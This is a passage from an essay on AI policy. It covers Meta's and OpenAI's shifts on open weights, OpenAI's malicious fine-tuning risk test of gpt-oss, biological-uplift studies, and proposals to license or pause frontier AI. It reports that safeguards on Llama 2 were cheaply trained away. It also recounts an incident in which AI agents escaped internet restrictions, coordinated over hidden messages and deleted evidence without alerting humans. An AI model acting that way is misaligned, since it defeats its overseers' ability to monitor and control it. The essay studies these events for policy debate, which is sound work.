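Zuckerberg drew a different conclusion from the Chinese models, arguing that American open models should be the best in the world and that the government should remove the obstacles to building them. Meta's safety policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, also leaves little room for an argument from marginal risk. It covers catastrophes that people could not bring about without general-purpose AI, so help with a weapon still counts as a danger even if a Chinese model already provides it.

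The commercial reasons are easier to find. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to distinguish itself from companies that keep their best models closed. A company that trails its rivals has less to lose by releasing its weights, and may attract developers who would otherwise choose a Chinese model. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* quotes Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who agreed with Zuckerberg about open source but argued that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems.

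Zuckerberg said that Meta would resume open releases now that its new laboratory was "up and running", as quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. This explanation of the timing is plausible but unrelated to safety. The commercial explanation is stronger for this reversal than for the previous one, because Meta became more willing to publish model weights while its own tests were finding more danger.

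Meta kept its promise about nine weeks later, on 15 October, when it published Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as the promised model. Lambert calls it the strongest American open model by quite some margin, though it still trails the best Chinese ones. It has 816 billion parameters, twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, but uses only 42 billion at a time. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it can run on two desktop Apple computers. This weakens Zuckerberg's 2025 worry that large models would be impractical for other people to use.

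By October Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model. Meta had released version 1.3 in September without deciding whether to publish its weights, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Wang then said that Meta would not open its strongest model but would continue to release good open ones, according to *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. In the ten weeks between the closed and open releases of version 1.2, Meta could observe how people used the model and add safety training, but it could also sell the model exclusively, so the delay alone does not show whether safety or sales mattered more.

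### OpenAI's closed years

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019, but released only a version with 124 million. It feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released two versions of intermediate size in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

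The staged release was a reasonable way to learn, but nine months without visible misuse of the smaller versions was only weak evidence about what people might do with the largest. Withholding the full-size model became less useful in August, however, when two recent graduates of Brown University published a copy they had trained themselves. OpenAI was not yet selling access to its models, so commercial pressure probably played little part in this episode.

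OpenAI's position changed in June 2020, when it offered its next model, GPT-3, through a commercial interface instead of publishing the weights. The first reason it listed was that sales would help pay for its research. It added that such a large model was difficult to run and that an interface made it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding even the model's size. In March 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told the technology site The Verge that OpenAI's earlier openness had been a mistake. He expected it to be obvious to everyone within a few years that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

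OpenAI still published some specialised models, such as the speech-recognition system Whisper, but it released no new open-weight language model for more than five years after GPT-2.

### Altman's admission

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered a question on Reddit about publishing weights. He said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at the company agreed and it was not the highest priority. On 31 March he announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight language model in the coming months.

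Altman did not cite any new safety finding, and the timing suggests that R1 influenced him. R1 gave users a strong reasoning model for free, which threatened OpenAI's sales of its own. It also reduced the marginal risk of another open release. R1 therefore gave OpenAI both a commercial motive and new evidence for changing its position, and it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

OpenAI said the eventual release would widen access to AI and let people build on American technology. Its choice of model suggests that it was also protecting its business. It published gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August 2025, and the larger one performed about as well as o4-mini, one of its smaller closed models. Two days later it released GPT-5 but kept the weights closed. Competition seems to best explain why OpenAI returned to open weights when it did, while evidence about safety had more influence on how it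 carried out the release.

### The attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Many safety tests check whether a model refuses dangerous requests. This says little about an open-weight model, whose users can train the refusals away. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. The imagined attacker had expertise and a large computing budget, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. The test had four steps:

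1. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with harmful requests.
2. They trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, using data from human experts and giving the model a web browser.
3. They trained another version to solve capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text.
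4. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with leading open-weight models, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's.

In both fields the altered models performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below "High", the level at which its Preparedness Framework calls for stronger safeguards. The biological version did somewhat better than other open models, but on most tests at least one of those models came close without any special training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models, but would not substantially advance them.

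The second comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because the researchers had optimised their own model for the tests but not the rival models. On the other hand, they could measure only what 2025 methods could bring out, and people can apply better methods to the same weights later. The test also covered only biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI asked outside experts, including the evaluation group METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. In July 2025 Altman had postponed the release, saying the company needed to run more safety tests and that weights could not be pulled back once they were out. OpenAI accepted this delay while Chinese competitors continued to publish weights, though it may also have used the time to improve the model.

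### What the earlier positions cost

Both companies had worded their commitments broadly enough to change course. Zuckerberg had committed Meta to open source but not to publishing any particular model. So he did not have to formally withdraw anything when he released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, or when he promised in August to release the weights of a later version. Muse Spark came out later than planned, but reports attributed this to the model's poor results, and there is no sign that the 2024 essay delayed it. The change hurt outside developers more than Meta, since many had built projects on Llama and now had no open successor from the company.

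In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had also predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. In a 2016 email that OpenAI released in 2024, Sutskever wrote that the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was acceptable not to share the science. These documents support the company's claim that closing its models did not betray its founding purpose.

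They do less to reconcile gpt-oss with Sutskever's 2023 prediction about open-sourcing AI. Altman did not try to reconcile the two and said the company had been wrong. Experiments by Dorison and colleagues suggest that audiences penalise people who abandon a course of action, which could explain why Zuckerberg preferred to say that his thinking had not changed. Altman's franker answer does not seem to have hurt OpenAI much, perhaps because the people who cared most about its closed models had wanted it to change. Still, Altman said that some colleagues disagreed, which suggests that the old position had supporters inside the company who may have slowed the return to open weights.

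Past advocacy probably had more effect on how much evidence each company felt it had to provide. OpenAI had warned about the misuse of published models since GPT-2, so a release without a convincing test would have looked hypocritical. Meta had argued for years that openness made AI safer, so it could publish with a shorter explanation. Neither company has said this, but it fits the evidence each provided on the day of release.

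### Deciding by judgement and deciding by test

Executives made the final decision at both companies, but outsiders could check the grounds for one release more easily than for the other.

| | gpt-oss-120b | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for release | Below OpenAI's "High" capability level | Meta's risk thresholds for release |
| Retraining to make the model dangerous | Described in a research paper | Not mentioned in the release announcement |
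| Evidence published with the weights | Model card and research paper | Model card, with a full evaluation report to follow |

Under Meta's framework, the company can release a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta chooses the safeguards partly based on how it will deploy the model. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approves the release. Wang, the Chief AI Officer, also leads the laboratory that builds the models.

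Meta announced that Muse Spark Open had received additional safety training because its weights would be public, and that it met the thresholds for release. But if version 1.2 was at least as capable as 1.1, which might have been high-risk without safeguards, the risk depends heavily on whether the new training could withstand a determined attempt to remove it. OpenAI had designed its test around this problem. Meta did not explain in its announcement how it dealt with the problem.

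In August Meta had also promised that its independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them. In its October announcement, Meta mentioned the framework but not a review by the board. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so directors may find it hard to block a release he wants.

A published test can also set too low a standard, especially if it compares a new model only with those already available. Suppose every developer is allowed to release a model 5 per cent more capable than the best existing open one. Ten releases in a row would then raise capability by 63 per cent without anyone having to decide whether the new level is safe. OpenAI reduced this problem by also requiring gpt-oss to stay below a fixed capability level.

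Thinking Machines Lab, another American developer of open-weight models, proposes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) to choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports. The company would test each model, release it in stages and help defenders prepare, which extends the approach OpenAI took with GPT-2. The last stage is still irreversible, so outsiders' criticism can affect the decision only if they see the full evidence before the weights are public. Neither OpenAI nor Meta showed the public the full evidence in advance, though OpenAI did consult reviewers it had chosen.

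## Proposals of 2023 to license or restrict open models

OpenAI and Meta decided for themselves which weights to publish. In 2023 several advocacy groups wanted governments to control that decision, because they expected future models to be able to cause catastrophes and knew that nobody could recall published weights. They proposed licences and other controls for models above fixed thresholds of compute, size or test performance. Legislators did not adopt those thresholds, some of which were low enough to cover models that thousands of developers already used.

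### Where the groups drew the line

In 2023, a year before its report on open weights, NTIA asked the public how to hold AI developers to account. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, replied with a proposal for licensing. It suggested that a model should count as a "powerful AI system" if it met any one of several tests, such as:

- about 10^23 FLOP of training compute, roughly what OpenAI had used for GPT-3 in 2020
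- 80 billion parameters
- a score above 70 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects

A critic who collected such proposals in January 2024 argued that the duties they attached to the systems they covered would in effect have stopped developers from publishing their weights. The Center for AI Safety gave its own readers a milder impression, writing in *AI Safety Newsletter #12* that licensing would probably not affect start-ups and open-source developers, since proposals at the time covered only a handful of models such as GPT-4 and Google's PaLM. That claim is hard to reconcile with a threshold at the level of GPT-3.

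The Center for AI Policy (2023), a new lobbying group in Washington, proposed a federal authority to monitor hardware and license frontier AI. Its definition covered models scoring 70 per cent on MMLU or trained on more than a trillion tokens. When a reader of its launch post asked why it had chosen 70 per cent, the group answered that Llama 2, then the best open model, scored 68.9 per cent. It argued that regulating weaker models would achieve little, because anyone could use Llama 2 instead, but that someone might plausibly turn a stronger model into something dangerous. It thought probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe, and wanted the authority to have power over any model that might.

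Other readers pointed out that dozens of modified versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70 per cent. The token test also covered Llama 2 and most of the open models published in the previous six months, although the group had said its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. The group responded by dropping the token test, promising to exempt existing open models, and acknowledging that the rules would affect people working with the large laboratories' models. It still wanted to prevent open models from becoming more capable.

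One reason for choosing low thresholds was that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model. One commenter supposed that a model becomes dangerous at 10^27 FLOP with current methods, and that the compute required halves each year. After ten years, the requirement would have fallen about a thousandfold, to 10^24 FLOP. If it halved every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, this would take less than seven years. A threshold that nobody intends to lower must therefore start far below the level that is currently dangerous, and it will at first cover many harmless models.

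### Which models a 10^23 threshold would have caught

The table applies the Center for AI Safety's compute figure to well-known open-weight models. The estimates use developers' published figures and either the rule of thumb for training compute or the number of chip-hours.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 8 × 10^22 | No |
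| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 7 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 4 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 3 × 10^24 | Yes |

By 2024 the threshold would have covered Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, because Meta had trained it on so much data. The Center for AI Safety also planned to update the figure as algorithms improved, which would have meant lowering it. However, an American licence would not have stopped the publication of R1 or of Falcon, which came from the United Arab Emirates.

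Nobody has publicly traced a catastrophe to any of these models. OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous and found that the resulting model added little to what other open models could do in biology. Smaller harms are hard to count because developers cannot see how people use downloaded weights.

The clearest harm came from open image generators, many of which can run on a phone or laptop. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) reports that people had used them to make large numbers of sexual images of real people without their consent. The Center for AI Safety's tests would have covered most useful language models but missed these image generators, because MMLU does not test image generation and the early versions of Stable Diffusion, the best-known open image generator, probably took less than 10^23 FLOP to train.

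### Llama 2 and the 1918 influenza virus

The groups were more worried about catastrophes than about present harms. Of the possible catastrophes, researchers studied biological weapons most closely. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues asked 17 people to pose as bioterrorists and find out how to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. They chose this virus partly because existing immunity makes it unlikely to spread widely today.

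The participants typed the same openly malicious requests into Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 70B and into a modified version. Outside developers had spent about $200 retraining the modified version to remove its refusals, and the researchers had trained it further on virology papers. Participants had one to three hours and could also search the web. Meta's version almost always refused, while the modified version almost always tried to help. No participant gathered everything needed to obtain the virus, though one came very close.

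The study showed that refusals offer little protection once weights are public, since removing them cost a tiny fraction of the roughly $5 million that Meta had spent on training. But it had no group that used only the web, so it could not show whether the model helped more than a search engine. Gopal and colleagues replied that they did not claim the information was unavailable elsewhere. They argued that a model acting as a patient tutor lets people judge more quickly whether a plan is feasible. That may well be true, but measuring the effect would still require a comparison with people who had no tutor.

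They wanted developers who release weights to be liable for catastrophic damage and to carry insurance against it, rather than be subject to a fixed compute threshold. Premiums would depend on a model's biological abilities, so a model without any would cost little to insure.

### RAND's trial

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, included the missing comparison group in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They gave twelve teams of three people seven weeks to plan a biological attack, with at most 80 hours of work per person. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet plus one of two unnamed chatbots from the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and security then rated the feasibility of every plan from 1 to 9.

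Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52 and teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and no team produced a satisfactory plan. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond these models' abilities.

With twelve teams, the trial could detect only a large effect. The reported t-value of −0.49 implies a standard error of about 0.45 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so the result is compatible with moderate help from the chatbots. Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. An additional team skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards scored 5.24, the highest of all, but the researchers attributed this to the team's careful reading of scientific papers. Two additional teams with little knowledge of biology or chatbots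 scored 2.12 and 1.25 despite having a chatbot.

The trial also covered only planning. Walsh (2024) thought RAND might have overstated its results by concluding that language models do not increase the risk of an attack. Mouton and colleagues did point out that laboratory work would probably be harder than planning, and advised continued monitoring as models improved.

The chatbots' safeguards, which Mouton and colleagues left in place, were a more serious limitation for the debate about open weights. One chatbot refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to the web, and working around the other's safeguards took time. Gopal and colleagues had removed the safeguards but lacked the comparison group that Mouton and colleagues had. OpenAI came closer to the right test in January 2024, when it compared biology experts using a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse with experts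 using only the internet. It found small gains that were not statistically significant.

### The argument from marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues used the weakness of this evidence to argue that policy on open models should rest on marginal risk, a standard that NTIA adopted a few months later. They proposed that anyone who warns of a danger should take six steps:

1. Describe the threat and who would carry it out.
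2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show what open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The Llama 2 study addressed only two of the steps and offered no evidence of what open models added. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the incomplete studies were insufficient to show an increased risk, not that they were wrong. Some of the 25 authors worked for Meta, GitHub or Hugging Face, which have an interest in open models. But the framework did not always favour openness. Using it, they rated the marginal risk as considerable for non-consensual sexual images and low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities.

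The standard objection is that a developer cannot undo a release, so evidence of harm may arrive too late to be useful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety group, told NTIA in March 2024 that there was no reliable way to determine a model's capabilities before training, or even to rule them out afterwards (MIRI 2024). If so, a developer could honestly find no marginal risk and still publish a dangerous model. Gopal and colleagues accepted that current models were arguably not yet too dangerous to publish, but were sure that future ones would be.

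The framework proposed by Kapoor and colleagues does not account for dangers that nobody has thought of. They said it was not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model, because it does not weigh risks against benefits. They did not say how much evidence a government needs before it restricts a model that cannot be withdrawn once released.

The objection is much stronger for a frontier model than for one like Llama 2. When Llama 2 was released in July 2023, people had already used the more capable GPT-4 for four months, which gave some warning of what a weaker open model could do. Tests like the one OpenAI later ran on gpt-oss may miss something, but they provide evidence without a disaster having to happen first.

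Restrictions could also have effects that are hard to reverse. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that if AI becomes extremely powerful, limiting access would leave it to those rich enough to train models or unscrupulous enough to steal them, and that these groups could become more powerful than any state. Like the argument for licensing, this argument depends on a forecast about models that did not yet exist.

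The Center for AI Policy itself relied on marginal risk when it set its threshold just above Llama 2's score. The disagreement was therefore mainly about what to do when nobody knows how a new model's risk compares with that of existing models. Advocates of licensing wanted the developer to show that a stronger model was safe, while Kapoor and colleagues wanted evidence of added risk before any restrictions.

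### The evidence of 2025

Newer models made RAND's result look dated. In April 2025 researchers published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. OpenAI's o3 answered about 44 per cent correctly, while expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. The test assessed advice and did not show that a novice could follow it in a laboratory. A later trial that Anthropic supported examined laboratory work directly.

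Companies added safeguards without waiting for that result. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological misuse, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar step in July with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies treated uncertainty as a reason for safeguards, much as advocates of licensing had wanted in 2023.

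This evidence supports the early concern about biology more than the early thresholds. It came from closed frontier models, whose developers could add safeguards and watch for misuse. Training Llama 2 took about eight times the compute at which the Center for AI Safety would have required a licence, and nobody showed that the model gave attackers more help than the web. Meta's risk assessments of Muse Spark suggest that open models have since come closer to the level that worried Anthropic and OpenAI.

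### Which groups moved

The Center for AI Policy left the clearest record of change.

| Date | Models or developers covered | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Models scoring 70 per cent on MMLU, among other tests | Licence |
| April 2024 | Models trained with at least 10^24 FLOP | Registration and monthly tests |
| April 2024 | Models scoring 80 per cent on chosen benchmarks, among other tests | Permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment |
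| April 2025 | Developers spending at least $1 billion on training | Independent audit and deployment permit |

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) was a draft bill that the group hoped members of Congress would adopt in whole or in part. It would have replaced the single licensing threshold with tiers, as the group had told its critics it would. The bill instructed officials to weigh the risks and benefits of open models rather than automatically reject them. In *RTFB*, Zvi (2024), a blogger who supported much of the bill, doubted that this instruction would make a difference. Applicants would have to show that they could trace a model's use, prevent dangerous modifications and shut the model down, which nobody can do once the weights are published. He concluded that no open model in the "high-concern" tier could reasonably qualify.

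The bill would also have required officials to review the thresholds for high-concern models every year and correct any that were inadequate. Zvi pointed out that this worked in one direction only, and wanted officials to also ask whether each threshold was still necessary. A separate provision would have let them update technical definitions, but its stated purpose was also to keep protection adequate.

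The Center for AI Policy (2025) proposed exempting any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training. At the prices used earlier to illustrate California's SB 1047, that sum would pay for a run of about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, far more than any model in the first table used. When the group retreated on its token test, it cited the models the test would have caught. But it described the new exemption as a way to target only the largest systems while protecting innovation, and cited no new finding about open models. Political realism probably influenced this change more than evidence did, although two years without a known catastrophe from small open models would have justified much of it.

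The Center for AI Safety also changed its position considerably. Its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, whose 10^26 threshold was a thousand times higher than the figure in the center's 2023 submission. The center does not appear to have explained the difference publicly. The Future of Life Institute, in its response to a Senate plan for AI, asked for thorough testing of advanced open-weight models and wanted developers to take all reasonable measures against harmful retraining. It did not ask for a general ban there, but given how cheaply the Llama 2 safeguards were removed, the effect of its proposal would depend on what a court considered reasonable.

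Legislators in California and New York also settled on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, far above the levels the groups had first proposed. According to the Center for Data Innovation, three American states had laws on the most capable models by 2026: California, New York and Illinois.

Those who had played down the risk show less sign of having changed their views. RAND is a partial exception, though it had never campaigned for open models. In 2025 two other RAND researchers, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, argued that current models did increase the risk of biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues had said their framework should guide new assessments as models improved, and their low risk rating for vulnerability searches was conditional on defenders keeping better access to the best tools. But the organisers of the July 2026 industry letter against curbs on open weights do not appear to have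 answered Amodei's biological counterexample to their claim that openness favours defenders.

The low thresholds of 2023 also made later proposals harder to defend. The critic who collected those thresholds in January 2024 argued that many future restrictions would probably be harmful too, because the arguments for them looked much the same as the earlier ones. When Amodei asked for mandatory testing in July 2026, he first had to deny that Anthropic had ever wanted to ban open models.

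## Calls for a pause, from the 2023 open letter onward

Licensing would have let AI development continue with official permission, but other campaigners wanted the most advanced projects to stop. In 2023 they asked for a six-month pause, and by 2025 many of them wanted a prohibition with no fixed end. No leading AI company agreed to the six-month pause, but in September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the whole industry to slow down.

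### The letter of March 2023

The best-known demand for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

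During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that systems following them were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, and liability for harm caused by AI.

The open letter did not define "more powerful". Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) referred to models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test, because a small model can outperform a larger one. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size secret, so other companies could not have applied the size test either.

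By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. Prominent signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu, Elon Musk and three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The organisers' list of prominent names included nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, so a six-month pause might have had little effect on the company. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July, before the six months would have ended. Biden's order of October 2023 acted on one of the lesser requests by requiring companies to report large training runs and computing clusters, but Trump later revoked it.

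### The letter's reasons, three and a half years later

The signatories gave their main reasons as four questions: should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might outsmart and replace us, or risk losing control of our civilisation? The answers are value judgements, but the signatories also assumed that each outcome was possible, and that assumption can be checked.

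The evidence for a flood of propaganda was weak at first. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI-generated content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated around that year's major elections. The count was Meta's own, would have missed AI-written text that nobody recognised, and predates much better models. AI had not automated all jobs by late 2026, but the signatories gave no date, so their prediction has not failed. Amodei still listed serious economic disruption as a risk in September 2026.

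The open letter was more accurate about nonhuman minds. Its claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" rested on two papers about GPT-4, one by OpenAI and the other by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. The claim gave GPT-4 too much credit. By November 2026, however, Amodei could write that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain", and several laboratories were using their models to help build the next ones.

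The fear of losing control gained a concrete example in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's network. Senator Bernie Sanders, relaying what he had learned from experts, says in *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026) that more than 1,000 AI agents got around the restrictions that kept them off the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and deleted evidence, and that none of them alerted a human. According to Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had been training models for months with access to what was effectively a shared message board, and discovered this only after the break-in. The damage was small and did not amount to a loss of control of civilisation. But the signatories had written that not even a model's creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control" it, and the incident fits that description better than anything GPT-4 did.

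Evidence cannot settle two of the claims in the 2023 open letter. The first is that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about whether to develop powerful AI. The second is that developers should build powerful systems only once there is good reason to be confident that the effects will be positive. This second claim puts the burden of proof on developers, and people who agree about every risk can still disagree about who should bear that burden.

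The letter's call for an immediate pause has held up worst. Nobody has traced a catastrophe to the models that followed GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, so the signatories seem to have been more right about where AI was heading than about how urgent a pause was. They were also optimistic about what six months could achieve. Companies wrote safety policies over the next two years, partly under a pledge made at a summit in Seoul, but each wrote its own. Anthropic did not promise outside evaluators continuous access to its work until September 2026.

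### From six months to a prohibition

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) made the demand open-ended. Its October 2024 proposal would have stopped the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people knew how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It also supplied the missing definition of such systems, covering any model that had more than 10^12 parameters, took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or was likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. The group accepted that people might never solve the safety problem, in which case the ban should be permanent.

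Four months later, PauseAI (2025) had replaced the mention of GPT-4 in its demand with "the most powerful general AI systems". It kept the two numerical limits, but instead of a comparison with GPT-4 it used a score of 86 per cent on the MMLU exam, where GPT-4 had scored 86.4 per cent. The group had updated its wording because many models had caught up with GPT-4 by then, but it had not moved the threshold. A pause at that threshold would now have covered the next version of many existing products.

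In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter text calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories wanted the prohibition to stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the text called for a ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

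Draft treaties went into more detail. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI above an agreed amount of compute. The fullest version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would:

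- ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP
- approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP
- prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities
- restrict research that would make general-purpose AI more capable

The upper limit is below the compute used for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Scher and colleagues chose it because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they considered a limit that was too high far worse than one that was too low. They added the research restrictions because better algorithms would gradually make a fixed limit ineffective. They estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year.

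The conditions for ending each restriction show what evidence its supporters would accept.

| Text | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months, with audited safety protocols in place |
| PauseAI, October 2024 | The same, with numerical limits | When people know how to build such systems safely and control them democratically |
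| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | After broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Runs above 10^24 FLOP and related research | Possibly after years of success on alignment problems, consensus on the methods, controls on misuse and a globally monitored project |

PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* also proposed resuming development once "provably safe AI" is possible, a higher standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. By April 2026, PauseAI no longer considered safety sufficient. It wanted a large enough coalition of countries to be able to veto the deployment of a safe superhuman system, for instance because they objected to its values (PauseAI, 2026). In September 2026, American lawmakers including Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Barrett's *Sanders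 unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Congress would have to repeal such a ban to end it, whatever new evidence emerged.

Technical evidence best explains the research restrictions in the draft agreement. The drafters cite measurements of algorithmic progress, and without that progress the restrictions would be unnecessary. A view the institute already held better explains the low cap. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had declined to sign the 2023 letter because he thought its proposal did not go far enough.

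Coalition building seems a better explanation for the 2025 statement. The organisers named only superintelligence, so they weren't asking people to give up the next version of ChatGPT, and they left out any numbers that supporters might have argued about. The resulting alliance was unusually wide. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, alongside the two men in its title. But the organisers also had new information, since several companies had by then openly made superintelligence their goal.

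Public opinion probably affected the presentation of these calls more than their substance. A comment under *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) cites a poll in which 64 per cent of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. This helps explain why the organisers made public support a condition. However, PauseAI cited the same range of 64 to 69 per cent support in 2024, 2025 and 2026, so a shift in opinion cannot explain its changes.

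### The objections of 2023

Opponents of the letter argued mainly that a pause was premature, that nobody could enforce it, and that computing power would build up during it and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities later.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in April 2023 that it was too early to discuss how to make human-level AI safe because nobody had a design for it. Amodei gives a different version of this objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because there was no good use for the extra time. He argues that models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them for alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

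LeCun's argument is much weaker now, because general-purpose systems advanced quickly without an agreed design for human-level AI. Amodei's is stronger, but it covers only laboratory research. The signatories also wanted to use the pause for audits, regulators and the tracking of computing clusters, none of which required a more capable model.

Scher and colleagues give the main reason not to wait for more informative models. Nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and once a developer has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as further training. As models improve, a pause becomes more useful for research but harder to enforce, and the two sides disagree about which effect matters more.

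The enforcement objection was fair in 2023. Bill Gates asked who could stop and whether every country would agree to, and the signatories had not explained how anyone would verify a pause. Campaigners have since proposed verifying one through the supply of advanced chips, which few companies make. That is a serious answer, but no government has tried it on the scale a treaty would need. Competition from China has also made a national pause less attractive. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, according to the estimate in the draft agreement.

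OpenAI had made the third argument a month before the letter, in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, the very document from which the signatories quoted a line about limiting the growth of compute. The company thought an early start would leave less of a "compute overhang", meaning a stock of chips that developers could suddenly put to use. The size of the jump depends on how long a pause lasts. If the largest training run would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, and chip production continued as before, then

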